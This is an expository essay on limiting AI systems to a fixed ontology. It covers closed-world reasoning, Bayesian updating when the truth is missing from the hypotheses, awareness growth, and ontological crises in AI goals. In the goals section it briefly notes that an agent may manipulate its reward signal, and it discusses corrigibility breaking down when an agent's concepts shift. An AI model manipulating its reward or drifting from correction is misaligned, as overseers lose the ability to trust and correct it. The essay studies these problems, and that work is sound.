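# Restricting AI reasoning to a fixed ontology, and what happens when the world exceeds it

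## What a fixed ontology is and why it has been proposed for AI

In computing, an ontology is the set of kinds of things, properties and relations that a system can represent. A pharmacy's ontology might contain the kinds "customer" and "drug", the property "dose", and a relation "takes" that links a customer to a drug. The word comes from philosophy, where it means the study of what exists, but Gruber (2009), in *Ontology*, describes the engineer's version as an artifact designed for modeling a domain, real or imaginary, by people and programs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontology and Information Systems*, computer scientists care much more about whether a category is useful in computation than whether it is metaphysically real.

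A fixed ontology is one that the system cannot extend or revise while it operates, though its designers may change it between versions. It usually comes with a closed vocabulary, a finite list of terms from which the system must build every statement or answer. The expert systems of the 1970s, which applied hand-written rules to a specialist field, worked this way. Several researchers now propose something similar for agents built on large language models, because they want systems that people can inspect and prove things about. The obvious worry is that the system will encounter something its concepts cannot express.

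### A triage system with five conditions

Take a program that sorts patients as they arrive at an emergency department. Its whole ontology fits on an index card:

- Kinds of things: patient, condition, action.
- Conditions: heart attack, stroke, asthma attack, fracture, infection.
- Actions: treat now, wait, send home.
- Properties of a patient: age, temperature, pulse.
- Relations: a patient *has* a condition; a patient *gets* an action.

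Three rules connect the conditions to the actions. A patient with a heart attack, a stroke or an asthma attack gets "treat now". A patient with a fracture or an infection, but none of those three emergencies, gets "wait". A patient with none of the five conditions gets "send home".

If a nurse enters that Ana has a stroke, the program derives the label "treat now" for her, and anyone can check that step. If Ana has a burn, the nurse can't enter it because the program has no term for burns.

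### Limits on belief, on goals and on output

"Fixing the ontology" can mean limiting what a system can believe, what its goals can refer to, or what it can output. People often apply an argument about one of these limits to another, where it may not hold.

The triage program can represent only five illnesses, so it has to record a patient with carbon monoxide poisoning as having one of those five or as healthy.

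Suppose a learned system with a detailed model of medicine replaces the program, and it is scored only on how fast patients with heart attacks, strokes and asthma attacks get treatment. This system can represent poisoning, but its goal gives it no reason to act when it detects a case. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) treats a goal as a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each state the agent's ontology can describe. To write that function by hand, a programmer needs an ontology she understands.

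Another approach limits only the system's output. For example, a language model could read the nurse's free-text notes and reason about them without restriction, but have to answer with the name of one of the three actions. Software can enforce this with constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would take the answer off the list. The model may well work out that the patient has inhaled carbon monoxide and answer "treat now". Gruber makes the general point that an agent can communicate through an ontology without storing its own knowledge in those terms. A short list of permitted answers therefore does not by itself make the reasoning behind them readable.

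Real designs mix these limits. In the robot planner of *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026), a vision-language model tags a scene with text such as "metal", and the software maps each tag to a formal class such as MetallicObject. Safety rules then apply to the classes, so they cannot use any detail that the mapping drops. The vision model can describe almost anything, but the safety check has a fixed ontology, and its rules do not change with the robot's experience.

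### What a missing fact means

A fixed list of terms leaves open how a system should treat an unrecorded fact. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) named the two main options. Under the closed-world assumption, a statement that the system cannot show to be true counts as false. Under the open-world assumption, it counts as unknown. Reiter illustrates the closed-world assumption with an airline database. If the database has no entry connecting Vancouver with Toulouse by Air Canada flight 103, the system concludes that the flight does not connect them.

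In symbols, let DB be the statements in the database. The closed-world assumption replaces DB with

DB ∪ {¬A : A is a basic fact that DB does not prove}.

Choosing between a closed-world and an open-world assumption changes the answers to ordinary questions. Reiter gives an example with four teachers, a, b, c and d, and a table showing that a and b teach student B. Under the closed-world assumption, the answer to "Who does not teach B?" is c and d. Under the open-world assumption, the answer is an empty list, because nothing in the table proves that c or d doesn't teach B.

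Back in the emergency department, Ben arrives and the nurse records only his age and temperature. Under the closed-world assumption, the program concludes that Ben is not having a stroke because it cannot prove that he is. It rules out the other four conditions in the same way and returns "send home". Under the open-world assumption, all five conditions remain unknown, no rule applies, and the program returns no action, so someone has to examine Ben. The vocabulary, rules and record are the same in both cases. A closed vocabulary therefore does not imply the closed-world assumption, and much of the danger people attribute to short lists of terms comes from that assumption.

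Imielinski (1999), in a review of *On Closed World Data Bases*, called the two readings equally reasonable. That is true of databases in general but less so of any particular one, because the closed reading, as Reiter noted, presumes total knowledge of the domain. An airline has total knowledge of its own timetable because it decides which flights exist, but a triage nurse who has known Ben for two minutes doesn't have total knowledge of him.

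The closed-world assumption can also make a consistent record contradictory. Suppose Ben is short of breath and the nurse records "heart attack or asthma attack". The database proves neither one, so the assumption adds that he has neither, which contradicts the nurse's entry. Reiter showed that this cannot happen in a consistent database made up only of Horn clauses, which are statements with at most one un-negated fact, such as "if stroke, then treat now". "Heart attack or asthma attack" is not a Horn clause because it has two un-negated facts, and much medical uncertainty takes this form.

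Reiter (1981), in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, separated the closed-world assumption from domain closure, the assumption that the individuals in the database are all the individuals there are. (He also listed a unique-names assumption, that different names pick out different individuals.) Applied to patients, domain closure means that a visitor who collapses in the corridor before registering does not exist, and the program can truthfully derive that every patient has an action. Applied to conditions, it means that there are only five illnesses in the world. Under the open-world assumption, the program leaves open whether Ben has each of the five, but domain closure still rules out a sixth. Without domain closure, a program could represent that Ben has some condition not on the list, even though it has no name for it.

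### How the world can exceed the list

An ontology mismatch is a difference between a system's concepts and the distinctions that matter in its situation. The table begins with a new case that the program handles, because not every new case is a mismatch.

| What turns up | In the triage system |
|---|---|
| A new instance of a known kind | Carla, whom the hospital has never seen, arrives with an ordinary stroke. |
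| A new kind | Dev has carbon monoxide poisoning, which is none of the five conditions. |
| A missing property | Two patients have the same fracture, but one takes blood thinners and the program has no field for that. |
| A boundary in the wrong place | "Infection" covers both a sore throat and sepsis, so both patients wait. |
| A term whose meaning has shifted | Nurses start to enter "infection" only after a laboratory test, so an untested patient with a high fever counts as having none. |

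Whether something counts as a new instance or a new kind depends on the task. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) describes a learner whose class "animal" has so far contained dogs and chickens, and which then encounters a tiger. The tiger still belongs under "animal", and the learner needs another class only if its task calls for one. A program that counts animals doesn't need one, but a program that decides which animals to let into the yard should have a separate class for tigers. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* (2024) makes a related distinction between two changes in an agent's beliefs. Coming to believe that a particular dog, Fido, exists is an "ontic shift", while coming to believe that there are no such things as dogs is an "ontological shift". Only an ontological shift affects the agent's concepts.

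A seemingly minor change to an object's properties can matter. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) describes a version of Monopoly in which the Boardwalk square changes from blue to lime green. Colours define the groups that a player must complete before building, so the owner of a lime-green Boardwalk can build on it at once. The same paper classifies an extra die as a new member of an existing class, and a new type of building, besides houses and hotels, as a new class. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) extends the list of novelties from objects to other agents, their actions and their goals, and includes "nuisance" novelties, which are technically new but make no difference to the agent.

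Misplaced boundaries and shifted meanings are probably the hardest mismatches to catch, because the record looks normal. The nurse has to search for a category for Dev's poisoning, which at least signals a problem, but the patient with sepsis fits easily under "infection" and is left in the waiting room. Fixed definitions partly remedy shifting terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives preventing "concept drift", in which programmers gradually use the same symbol for different things, as one of the main reasons to write an ontology. However, nurses can still enter a term in a way that doesn't match its written definition.

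### Why people want the restriction

The most intuitive reason to fix an AI's ontology is that humans can then read its reasoning. The triage program, for example, gets from "stroke" to "treat now" in one line. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* describes the opposite case, an advanced AI that thinks in terms of exotic physics. People inspecting it would struggle to tell an honest explanation from a misleading one, just as someone in the year 500 would if a modern physicist explained electronics to them.

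Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, discusses the looser restriction of building powerful AI only from algorithms that humans understand and preventing it from rewriting itself extensively. The entry argues that this would make it much simpler to connect the AI's concepts to things in the world. A contributor to the discussion below it adds that the AI's representations might stay transparent enough for people to monitor its thoughts. Another replies that the plan amounts to building inefficient systems and persuading everyone else to do the same, which he expects to fail unless the world becomes very alarmed. A third asks about an agent that starts with one set of features and gradually replaces them with better ones. Such an agent could run a fixed, well-understood algorithm and still end up with concepts that nobody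 chose, so keeping its reasoning readable seems to require limits on its concepts as well as its code.

The more technical reason to fix an ontology is that safety proofs need one. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a safety guarantee for AI systems with three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification states formally which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the model. The specification can only use distinctions that the world model contains, so people have to settle on those distinctions before they can prove anything. Dalrymple and colleagues want a model that people can understand, and they accept that it may be incomplete, as long as it has enough detail for the specification.

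Restricting the language also makes the checking feasible. In first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", a proof search may run forever when no proof exists. Description logics, the restricted languages in which engineers write many ontologies, guarantee that every query finishes. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) relies on this to check the behaviour of business software agents. With a restricted vocabulary, its software can test in polynomial time whether something belongs to a given class, so the work grows manageably as the ontology grows.

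In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) consider agents that couple a language model to a general-purpose computer. They prove that no algorithm can predict, for every such agent, whether it will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. If the agent's memory and running time are finite, prediction is possible in principle but still intractable.

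One way around that result is to check each action when it is proposed instead of trying to predict it. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) does this for healthcare billing and software vulnerability disclosure. A human expert writes the ontology, and a language model derives the agents' jobs from it. The agents can propose any action. A separate component, the meta-agent, checks each proposal against a list of invariants (statements that must always be true), and only the meta-agent can change the shared record.

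Sterling gives the example of a $100,000 budget and two agents, one able to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. If each sees only its own accounts, both may spend, and together they exceed the budget by $5,000. The meta-agent sees both proposals and rejects one. Sterling proves that the invariants hold despite hallucinations, tool errors and deliberate attacks on the agents, provided that changes pass through the meta-agent. The proof does not show that the invariants themselves are correct, and the system will enforce a wrong one just as strictly.

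*AI and World Models* (2026) takes the cautious view to its conclusion with the principle "If you don't understand it, don't let it happen". This principle suits a chatbot better than an emergency department, where leaving Dev in his chair is also a decision. Refusal has drawbacks in other settings too. The planner in *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* took no unsafe actions when run with a small language model, Qwen-7B, but it also completed no tasks.

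The last reason for fixing an ontology is to keep an agent's goals stable. Suppose designers make an agent corrigible, meaning willing to accept human correction, and it later revises its picture of the world so thoroughly that "human being" is no longer one of its categories. It is unclear what the agent would then do, and *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* raises the possibility of "locking" the ontology to prevent this. De Blanc calls the underlying problem an ontological crisis. Both works also recognize that a lock would limit the agent. An agent that cannot form new concepts may be unable to form the beliefs that need them, and de Blanc writes that "an agent with a fixed ontology is not a very powerful agent". A stable goal also need not be a good one, since "treat strokes quickly" keeps its meaning even as Dev gets worse.

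### What theory, field records and experiments can contribute

Theory can only partly settle whether these benefits outweigh the drawbacks. A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including cases nobody has thought of. For example, Reiter's contradiction will appear in any closed-world database that contains an "either-or" statement without recording which option is true. But a hospital can't use a theorem to work out how often it will see patients like Dev.

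Field records can show that mismatches happen in real use and what harm they do, but they are weaker evidence about causes. Investigators mostly write reports when something has gone wrong, and they can rarely repeat the events with a longer list of categories.

A researcher can do that rerun as an experiment, changing only the vocabulary and counting the errors. But the result may not hold under other conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in. That record supports a low failure rate on similar roads, but the rate may not hold if human drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. The choice of measure also matters. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warns that accurate predictions do not establish safety, because errors in observation, memory or execution can still lead to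 unsafe decisions. A triage program could score 100% on patients who have one of its five conditions, but we could not infer anything about Dev from that score.

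## Theory of belief: a reasoner whose hypotheses leave out the truth

A reasoner that updates its beliefs flawlessly can still become almost certain of something false if the truth is not among its hypotheses, and more data usually makes it more certain. Letting the triage program hold degrees of belief instead of flat labels may therefore not alert the nurse to a missing diagnosis. The program might give Dev, the patient with carbon monoxide poisoning, a 40% chance of infection and a 30% chance of stroke, and the nurse could see from the spread that something was odd. But it could also become almost certain of one wrong diagnosis.

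### Updating over a fixed list

Bayesian updating starts from a list of hypotheses, each of which gives a probability to every possible observation. The reasoner assigns each hypothesis H a starting probability P(H), called the prior. When evidence E arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new probability, the posterior:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(E | H), the likelihood, is the probability of the evidence if H is true. P(E) is the average of the likelihoods over all the hypotheses on the list, weighted by their priors. With two hypotheses, it is easier to use odds, because the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the likelihoods.

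The probabilities of the hypotheses on the list add up to 1, so any hypothesis outside the list effectively has probability zero. Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, so no amount of evidence can raise it from zero. The standard theory therefore needs to assume realizability, which means that the process that produces the data is one of the hypotheses on the list. Wenmackers and Romeijn's *New Theory about Old Evidence* (2016) describes this assumption as implicit in standard Bayesianism. It resembles the domain closure that Reiter identified in databases. If realizability holds and the hypotheses make different predictions, belief converges on the truth as data accumulate.

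### Where belief goes when the truth is missing

Suppose a coin lands heads half the time, but a reasoner has only two hypotheses about it, that the probability of heads is 0.3 or that it is 0.8. The reasoner starts with even odds and sees 50 heads in 100 tosses. The odds for 0.3 over 0.8 are now

(0.3 × 0.7)⁵⁰ / (0.8 × 0.2)⁵⁰ = (0.21 / 0.16)⁵⁰ ≈ 800,000 to 1.

The reasoner is almost certain of one of its two hypotheses, even though both are wrong. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the odds in favor of that hypothesis would be about 10⁵⁹ to 1.

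Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed where belief ends up in general. It concentrates on whichever listed hypotheses are closest to the truth, where "closest" means having the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the true process gives observation x the probability p(x) and the hypothesis gives it q(x), the divergence is

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)],

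summed over all possible observations. It measures how much worse the hypothesis predicts than the truth would, on average, per observation. It is zero if the two match exactly and infinite if the hypothesis rules out something that can actually happen.

For a finite list and independent observations, let S be the set of hypotheses with the smallest divergence. As long as that divergence is finite and S has a prior above zero, Berk's result is that

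P(S | x₁, …, xₙ) → 1 as n → ∞.

This happens because each observation adds, on average, the difference between two hypotheses' divergences to the logarithm of the odds between them. For the coin, the divergence is about 0.087 for the hypothesis 0.3 and 0.223 for 0.8. The difference of 0.136 per toss adds up to 13.6 over 100 tosses, which multiplies the odds in favor of 0.3 by e¹³·⁶, or roughly 800,000. Kleijn and van der Vaart's *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (2006) extended the result to models that a finite set of parameters cannot describe.

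"Closest" in this sense doesn't always match ordinary distance. Suppose an event happens 10% of the time and the two hypotheses put it at 1% and 20%. The 1% hypothesis is nearer by subtraction, but its divergence is about 0.144, against 0.037 for the 20% hypothesis, because divergence is large when a hypothesis gives a fairly common event a very low probability. Belief therefore goes to the 20% hypothesis.

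Berk showed that the posterior need not converge and can continue to shift among several hypotheses. Suppose a reasoner considers only two hypotheses about a fair coin, that its probability of heads is 0.3 or that it is 0.7. Both are equally far from the truth. After 55 heads in 100 tosses, the reasoner favours 0.7 by about 4,800 to 1, and after 45 heads it favours 0.3 by the same odds. If the tossing goes on forever, the reasoner will keep alternating between near certainty in one hypothesis and near certainty in the other.

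How much harm this does depends on which hypotheses are listed and how the beliefs will be used. If the list had included 0.49, the reasoner would have settled on it, which is false but good enough for almost any bet. Every practical model is wrong in a similar way. Dev's case is worse because the listed diagnosis that best fits the symptoms may lead to the wrong action. The closest match for a headache and nausea could well be "infection", and patients diagnosed with an infection have to wait.

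### Why the reasoner's confidence gives no warning

The figure of 800,000 to 1 compares the two hypotheses only with each other. Both gave the observed tosses a very low probability, but Bayes' rule divides by P(E), which is just as small, so the poor fit they share cancels out. The posterior therefore doesn't reflect that the missing hypothesis, 0.5, would have made the observed sequence about 6,100 times more probable than 0.3 did.

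Repeated surprises don't help either, unless the designers add something to the model. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) describes agents that abandon their beliefs about cause and effect when observations contradict them. Even after several revisions, the basic agent still acts with certainty that the truth lies within its current set of models.

A reasoner can detect the problem with a separate test of fit, which checks whether a hypothesis could plausibly have produced data like these, without comparing it to the alternatives. If the probability of heads were 0.3, 100 tosses would give about 30 heads, with a standard deviation of 4.6, and the chance of 50 or more would be about 1 in 45,000. The hypothesis 0.8 fits even worse, so a reasoner that ran this test would reject every hypothesis on its list.

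Someone has to choose what the test measures, such as the number of heads, and how extreme a result should count as a misfit, because Bayes' rule doesn't specify either. A low likelihood alone doesn't show a misfit, since any exact sequence of 100 tosses is very improbable even under the true hypothesis. A test that only counts heads will miss other faults, such as a coin that strictly alternates between heads and tails.

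Committed Bayesians have distrusted such tests for related reasons. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, a founding work of Bayesian decision theory, put "almost all tail-area tests" among the ill-founded devices of the rival, frequency-based school. (A tail-area test, like the one above, uses the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed.) The coin example suggests that this is too harsh, at least for a reasoner whose list may be incomplete. The test can show that the list needs another look, though it doesn't reveal what the truth is. Another response is to change the updating rule. Bervoets, Faure and Renou identify a way even a lone learner may benefit from departing from Bayes' rule when none of its candidates is exactly true.

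### Small worlds and grand worlds

Savage did not think his own theory applied everywhere. He distinguished a small world, a simplified description suited to one decision, from the grand world, which includes everything that matters to the person deciding. In *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (Probability Management, 2020), his son quotes the two proverbs Savage used to frame the issue. His theory follows "Look before you leap", and the opposing view is "You can cross that bridge when you come to it".

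In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) says Savage expected people to form a prior by imagining every piece of information they might receive, noticing where their reactions would be inconsistent, and adjusting their beliefs until they were consistent. Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to use the theory outside small worlds, where people can do this. Binmore counts a game as a small world almost by definition, but he counts science as a large one because scientists can't even guess which possibilities their successors will consider. He blames later economists for dropping Savage's restriction. He argues that if something happens whose implications a person never explored, it can be rational to rethink the whole problem instead of applying Bayes' rule to the old beliefs.

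An emergency department looks like a small world on an ordinary day, which makes a list of five conditions and three actions attractive. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) offers a defence of short lists. It models a decision maker with limited memory and calls a problem "big" when there are many possible states relative to that memory. In some big worlds, the best strategy is to ignore certain states altogether and learn about the rest properly, which is never the best strategy in small worlds. So a limited system may do better with an incomplete list than with a complete one it can't handle, but this doesn't help a patient whose condition is among the ignored states.

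Savage also had to explain why decisions made in a small world should agree with those a person would make in the grand one. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) objects that he did so by retreating to an ideal in which a decision already reflects every relevant consideration, so spelling out more of them can't change it. The paper treats such changes of decision as "a fact of life" and proposes that reasoners enlarge their small worlds as they deliberate. A system with a fixed ontology can't do that while it operates.

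### The catch-all hypothesis

The simplest repair is to add "something else" to the list of hypotheses. Philosophers call this the catch-all hypothesis. It restores the guarantee that something on the list is true, but it creates a new problem, which an example from Wenmackers and Romeijn illustrates.

A food inspector believes that each dish from a safe kitchen has a 1% chance of carrying salmonella and each dish from an unsafe kitchen a 20% chance. She tests five dishes and all five are positive. The probability of this result is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, if the kitchen is safe, and 0.2⁵, or about 0.0003, if it is unsafe. She should therefore favour "unsafe" by more than three million to one. But a sensible inspector would wonder whether her test strips were contaminated, which would make every test positive. Standard Bayesianism gives her no way to consider this possibility, because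 it was not among her hypotheses.

Suppose she had reserved 1% of her belief for "something else" and split the rest equally between the two kitchens. To update, she needs the probability of five positives if something else is true. She has no way to choose that number, because "something else" covers both contaminated strips, which make five positives certain, and strips that never react, which make them impossible. Her posterior for "unsafe" is nearly 100% if she sets the likelihood at 0, but about 1.6% if she sets it at 1.

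Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this and leave the number blank. Following the philosopher Abner Shimony, they also leave the catch-all's prior unspecified. The unknown quantities cancel in any comparison between two listed hypotheses, so the inspector can still favor "unsafe" over "safe" by three million to one, but she can't say how probable either is on its own. In one version of their scheme, she leaves the catch-all out of her calculations, and every probability is then conditional on the truth being on her list. That is a sensible way to read the output of any system with a fixed list, including the 800,000 to 1 for the coin.

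When she thinks that the strips might be contaminated, she separates that hypothesis from the catch-all and retroactively gives it a prior. With a prior of 1%, the five positives she already has favour it over "unsafe" by about 60 to 1. The theory doesn't cover the decision to look for a new hypothesis, though Wenmackers and Romeijn note that very low likelihoods for all the listed hypotheses will typically prompt it.

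*On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that giving new hypotheses credit for old data removes the standard guarantee that belief will converge on the truth, even if someone eventually proposes the true hypothesis. People could keep proposing false hypotheses tailored to past data, and each would get credit for "predicting" what had already happened. The paper proposes giving new hypotheses no credit for old data. This restores a version of the guarantee, but the inspector would then need to test more dishes before she could blame the strips.

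Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, doubt that the catch-all makes sense from the reasoner's point of view. "None of the above" has a definite meaning only relative to a complete set of possibilities, and a person who can't articulate those possibilities seems to have no access to such a set. de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, replies that the case against catch-alls fails and that orthodox Bayesianism is well suited to new possibilities. Steele and Stefánsson concede that people hold beliefs about many things they can't define precisely. Their objection seems weaker for engineered systems, where a designer can give "none of these five conditions" a clear enough meaning, but the catch-all's missing likelihood is still a problem in those systems.

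### Adding a possibility to the list

Economists and philosophers have also studied what should happen to old beliefs once a new possibility has a name. The best-known proposal comes from Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*. Their rule keeps the ratios between old probabilities the same. If A and B are incompatible possibilities that the reasoner already considered, P is the old probability and P⁺ the new one, then

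P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B).

Suppose a doctor gives Dev a 60% chance of infection, 30% of stroke and 10% of heart attack, then thinks of carbon monoxide poisoning and gives it 20%. Under the rule, the other three must shrink to 48%, 24% and 8%, so infection remains twice as likely as stroke. The rule does not determine how much probability poisoning should get.

Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later allowed a discovery to rule out some of the old possibilities. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) points out that simply applying the rule could be a mistake when an opponent reveals the new possibility, because the opponent may be doing so strategically.

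Steele and Stefánsson argue that reverse Bayesianism fails whenever the new possibility is evidence about the old ones. In one of their examples, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He concludes that they are having an affair and aren't just good friends. Then someone suggests that they might be planning his surprise party. He now reasonably thinks an affair is less likely relative to friendship, but the rule requires the ratio of the two probabilities to stay fixed.

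A defender of the rule could split the episode into two steps, a growth in awareness that preserves the ratios and then ordinary learning that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson reply that no event causes the second step. They conclude that the rule holds only when the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison.

Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, raises a deeper difficulty with two cases that have the same logical form. In one, a guest at Bob's flat hears singing in the shower. She knows that Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there, and gives each an even chance of being the singer. Then it occurs to her that there may be another tenant. In the other case, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and she believes that the tails side always shows a lion. Then she learns that some coins show Stonehenge instead. The numbers after each discovery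 are only examples:

| Case | Before | A sensible revision |
|---|---|---|
| Singer in the shower | Landlord 0.5, Bob 0.5 | Landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, other tenant 0.2 |
| Coin toss | Heads 0.5, lion 0.5 | Heads 0.5, lion 0.4, Stonehenge 0.1 |

In the flat, the landlord and Bob should stay equally likely, so the chance that the singer is a tenant rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Applying the same pattern to the coin would make tails more likely than heads just because tails comes in two designs, which is absurd. No rule based only on the old probabilities and the logical relations between the possibilities can get both cases right, so the guest also needs to know something about how coins and households work.

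Mahtani's explanation is that people already have dispositional attitudes towards possibilities they have never consciously considered. For example, someone who had often visited Bob's cosy flat would be astonished to hear of another tenant, while a first-time visitor to a large shared house would not. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, instead takes her cases to show that a theory must describe how the set of possibilities changes before it describes how to spread belief over that set. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, judges that there is still no satisfactory account of this, whereas the theory of learning from evidence is well developed.

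A designer who adds a sixth condition to the triage program's fixed ontology has to reconsider how it bears on the original five, not just insert a row and rescale the others. It also matters when the omission is discovered. *Open-minded updatelessness*, a forum post about advanced AI, warns that a system could make a catastrophic strategic commitment because its prior lacked an important hypothesis, and discover the omission only after committing itself.

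### Can AI systems extend their own concepts?

All of these theories take the new possibility as given and cover only how to respond to it. Whether an AI system could come up with one itself is a separate dispute. In *A line in the sand* (February 2025), Benzon divided AI systems into "ontologically restricted" ones, which stay within the concepts they were trained on, and "ontologically open" ones, which can go beyond them. He placed every existing system in the restricted group. He argued that chatbots learn from texts that people wrote within existing ontologies, and that going further would take agency and curiosity, which a system that does nothing until prompted doesn't have. Benzon also drew on Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, to argue that the most important new ideas replace the framework people had been thinking in. He thought a person working with a chatbot might come up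 with such an idea, but saw no chance that the chatbot would.

In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, finding an approximation even slightly better than a standard method's is NP-hard. Software can check a version of the proof. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, published the first reactions of his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. Work in this area relies on codes, which write a candidate solution so redundantly that a few spot checks can expose errors. Moshkovitz wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" that is neither the long code nor the short code specialists already knew. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, made fun of the view that AI merely combines known ideas while mathematicians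 come up with new ones.

The proof is strong evidence against Benzon's broad claim, because an AI trained on existing texts constructed a mathematical object that a leading specialist had never seen. It doesn't refute his narrower point about frameworks, since a human, Subhash Khot, had posed the conjecture in established terms, and the new code is defined using existing mathematics. The code is a new ontology only if a new combination of old terms counts as one. The triage program can't make even new combinations, but mathematicians regularly add definitions without changing their basic axioms. Restricting an AI's basic vocabulary would therefore do little to limit its concepts if it could still define new terms.

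Those new terms can also be hard for people to follow. Moshkovitz called the construction "alien craziness" and found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She asked another AI model to state clearly what one component of the proof was supposed to do, and it pieced the answer together from claims scattered across the paper.

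## Theory of goals: values defined in terms that later prove inadequate

An agent that can add concepts to its world model can escape some of the errors caused by a fixed list of hypotheses, but its goal may still refer to the old concepts. Suppose a learned triage system earns credit for treating heart attacks quickly. Further training leaves it with a model of medicine that describes arteries, oxygen and damaged tissue but has no state called "heart attack". The system now predicts better, but it can't tell which predicted futures deserve credit.

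De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. The goal is a function U: O₀ → ℝ that assigns a number to every state of the old ontology O₀, but to no state of a new ontology O₁. In his example, an agent must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not refer to atoms at all, and the agent can't plan until something connects the new states to the old goal.

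A designer can avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Marcus Hutter, does this by maximizing a reward signal. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world. The signal is only a proxy for those effects, and the agent may try to manipulate it.

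### Translating a goal between two models

De Blanc's alternative is to translate each new state into old ones with a function φ: O₁ → O₀. The agent uses U(φ(s)) as the utility of a new state s. Because a new state may correspond to several old ones, φ returns probabilities over old states, and the new state's utility is the average of their utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

He works this out for finite-state models, which have a limited number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to its next state, and that state produces a sensor reading. A matrix Tˣ holds the probability of each move under action x, and a matrix A holds the probability of each reading in each state. Both models must have the same actions and possible readings.

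The translation should depend on how the states behave and not on their names. De Blanc therefore adds a second map from old states to new ones, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse, and looks for the pair of maps that lets each model simulate the other as well as possible. To predict an action in the new model, for example, the agent translates its state into old terms, applies the old model, and translates the result back. The search minimizes the total error

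Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹),

where D adds up the Kullback-Leibler divergences of the matrices' columns. (The two sensor terms here follow de Blanc's description in words, because the matrix sizes in his printed formula don't match.)

De Blanc's test case is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four places. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc thinks the agent should still go to the right end, or possibly to the place one step short of it, and that any other answer would be counterintuitive.

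His program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. It got stuck in several local optima, which are solutions that no small change improves even though better ones exist elsewhere. The best of ten runs gave this translation:

| Place in the five-place corridor | Corresponding place in the old corridor | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with probability of about one half each | 0 |
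| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The agent goes to the right end, as it should. But this goal is easy to translate because the right end has its own sensor reading. If the goal had been to stand in the second place from the left, the same map would give the middle of the new corridor a utility of 0.503, a value nobody chose. De Blanc observes that translating a state there and back nearly recovers it, but the middle place comes back as itself with a probability of only 0.276.

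He calls the method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large ontologies. It also doesn't cover continuous models or an agent whose sensors change. The local optima seem a more serious problem here than in ordinary prediction, since two runs that stop at different maps can give the same agent different goals.

### The diamond maximizer

The corridor's designer can see both models in full. In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) set a problem in which nobody has that advantage: write a program that would turn as much matter as possible into diamond, given practically unlimited computing power. He chose diamond because it has a precise definition, carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. This removes the complexity of human values from the problem, so any remaining difficulty must have another cause. Even this definition originally said three atoms, and was corrected after a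 reader asked whether it should be four.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* separates two difficulties. The first is an unknown substrate, where the programmers may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of. They can define carbon by its six protons and protons by their quarks, but something unknown may lie beneath quarks. The second is an unknown representation, where they may know exactly what a diamond is but not how to find one in the agent's model. A program that perfectly predicts a camera's images need not contain any part that people could recognize as standing for diamonds.

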